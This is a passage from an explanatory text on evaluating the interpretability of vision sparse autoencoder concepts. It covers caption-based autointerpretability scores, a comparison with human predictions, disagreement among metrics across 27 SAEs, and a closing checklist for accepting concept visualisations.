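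Across 835 models, those that classified images more accurately tended to get lower scores. Testing this many models is more informative than comparing six, but the simulated viewer can also answer by elimination. It compares images by overall similarity, so it can't distinguish activation caused by a bird from activation caused by the branch beneath it. A concept for stripes might also get a low score because a striped scarf doesn't look like a zebra overall.

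*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate automatic measures of how clear a concept's examples are and whether they show several distinct things.

### The autointerpretability score

Another kind of automatic test asks whether a verbal description of a concept is good enough to predict its activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) traces the approach to a 2023 method from OpenAI for neurons in language models. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to vision SAEs:

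1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and have LLaVA 1.5, a model that describes images, write a caption for each of the 16 cells.
2. Average the SAE scores for one direction within each cell, and convert the averages to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
3. Find the ten images with the highest average score. Give a language model the captions and scores from five of them, and ask for one sentence about what the high-scoring cells share.
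4. Give the model that sentence and the captions from the other five images and five random ones. Ask it to predict a score for each of the 160 cells.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real scores. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the predictions are no use.

For one direction, the model wrote a description about green vegetation, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the real scores. It predicted 9 for several cells whose real score was 5, but such differences in scale do not affect a correlation.

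A description can also score fairly well without identifying the right part of the image. Suppose half the cells in the five high-scoring images have a real score of 8 and all other cells have a real score of 0. If a vague description leads the model to predict 8 for every cell in those five images and 0 for every cell in the random ones, the correlation is 0.58. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that shortcuts in the evaluation data for language models can also inflate this kind of score.

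#### Agreement with people

Chiaburu and colleagues gave people the same task with images instead of captions. The 16 participants who remained after exclusions studied two directions, one for branches and one for water, and predicted scores on a simpler scale from 0 to 2.

The researchers scored each test image twice, once from the language model's predictions and once from the participants'. Across 14 images, the correlation between the two scores was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). They left out six other images because the real scores were zero in every cell. The language model did better than the average participant on both directions, with 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water.

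The interval is wide, so the agreement could be anything from weak to strong. The study also covers only two directions, both with an obvious name. It suggests that the same images are difficult for the language model and for people, but it can't show that the score ranks concepts by how easy people find them.

#### Low scores

The main experiments covered 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE types, three vision encoders and three image collections. The averages for individual SAEs ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The table shows the mean for each SAE type.

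| SAE type | Directions active per patch | Variance reproduced | Mean autointerpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 50% | 93–99% | 0.26 |
| TopK, which keeps a fixed number active | 20% | 90–99% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit, which adds directions one at a time | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.35 |

All the SAEs reproduced the activations well, even those with the lowest scores. But the low scores may not be typical of vision SAEs. The first two types had thousands of active directions for each patch, compared with 38 in the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues. Chiaburu and colleagues also tested only the 200 of 12,288 directions with the highest average activation, and directions that are active almost everywhere are probably among the hardest to describe.

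### What captions leave out

One objection to the score is that captions lose visual detail. A direction might respond to a particular spacing of feather barbs, while the caption reads only "brown and white feathers". A low score could mean that the concept is unreadable, that the caption left out the relevant detail, or that the language model made a mistake. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and found that most of the common words in the descriptions were rather generic.

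The grid loses detail too. In an encoder with 196 patches, each cell covers about 12 of them, so a concept active on a single patch has its score divided by about 12. A cell's caption also can't explain a concept that responds to something elsewhere in the image, such as the directions active on the grass around a rabbit.

The captions contain some useful information. When the researchers shuffled them between cells, the average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to −0.01. A high score is therefore reasonable evidence that a description captures something about the concept, but a person might still understand a low-scoring concept from the images. Newer models can take the images as input directly, which would remove the captioning step.

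### Measures that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the autointerpretability score with six other measures across the 27 SAEs: reconstruction, sparsity, the similarity between directions, how far directions lie from real activations, how often concepts appear together, and the monosemanticity score. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had an absolute correlation above 0.6, and two of those three had the opposite sign to the one expected. For example, sparser SAEs tended to contain more similar pairs of directions, although the theory behind SAEs predicts that sparse codes go with nearly perpendicular directions.

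Some of this disagreement comes from how the measures work. The similarity measure uses only the two most alike directions in the dictionary, so one duplicate pair among 12,288 directions can determine the result. This study also used the published formula for the monosemanticity score, which penalises rare concepts. A direction that is fully active on 1% of images would score only about 0.0001, even if those images were all identical. This penalty may partly explain why the matching pursuit SAEs had the lowest average monosemanticity scores but the highest autointerpretability scores.

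The comparison is between whole SAEs, so two measures could disagree about which SAE is best and still agree about which directions within one SAE are easiest to interpret. Still, a good score on one measure, especially reconstruction or sparsity, is not enough to accept a set of pictures.

### What prediction tests miss

All these tests measure how well viewers can predict when a concept is active. A viewer might do this perfectly for a water concept without knowing whether the model uses it to recognise boats, or whether it affects the answer at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a separate measure, debugging utility, which compares how often people fix a model's errors with and without an explanation. The test in which participants judged whether a black border had influenced a model comes closer to this than choosing between two photographs does.

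Someone can also alter a display without changing the model's behaviour, so a convincing picture is not proof of how the model works.

### A checklist for accepting a visualisation

The first six questions apply to any claim about what a concept responds to. The last applies only to claims about the model's decisions.

1. Did viewers make predictions about new images that were not in the display?
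2. Did they do clearly better than people who judged the same pairs without the picture, and does a control rule out elimination?
3. Did the test include middling scores and pairs with similar backgrounds?
4. Did the researchers choose the concepts at random, or at least say how many they examined before choosing?
5. Does the caption give the probe set, the scores of the displayed images and the rule for selecting them?
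6. Does a second kind of evidence, such as an attribution map or an edited image, support the same name?
7. Does changing the concept's strength change the model's answer in the way the claim predicts?
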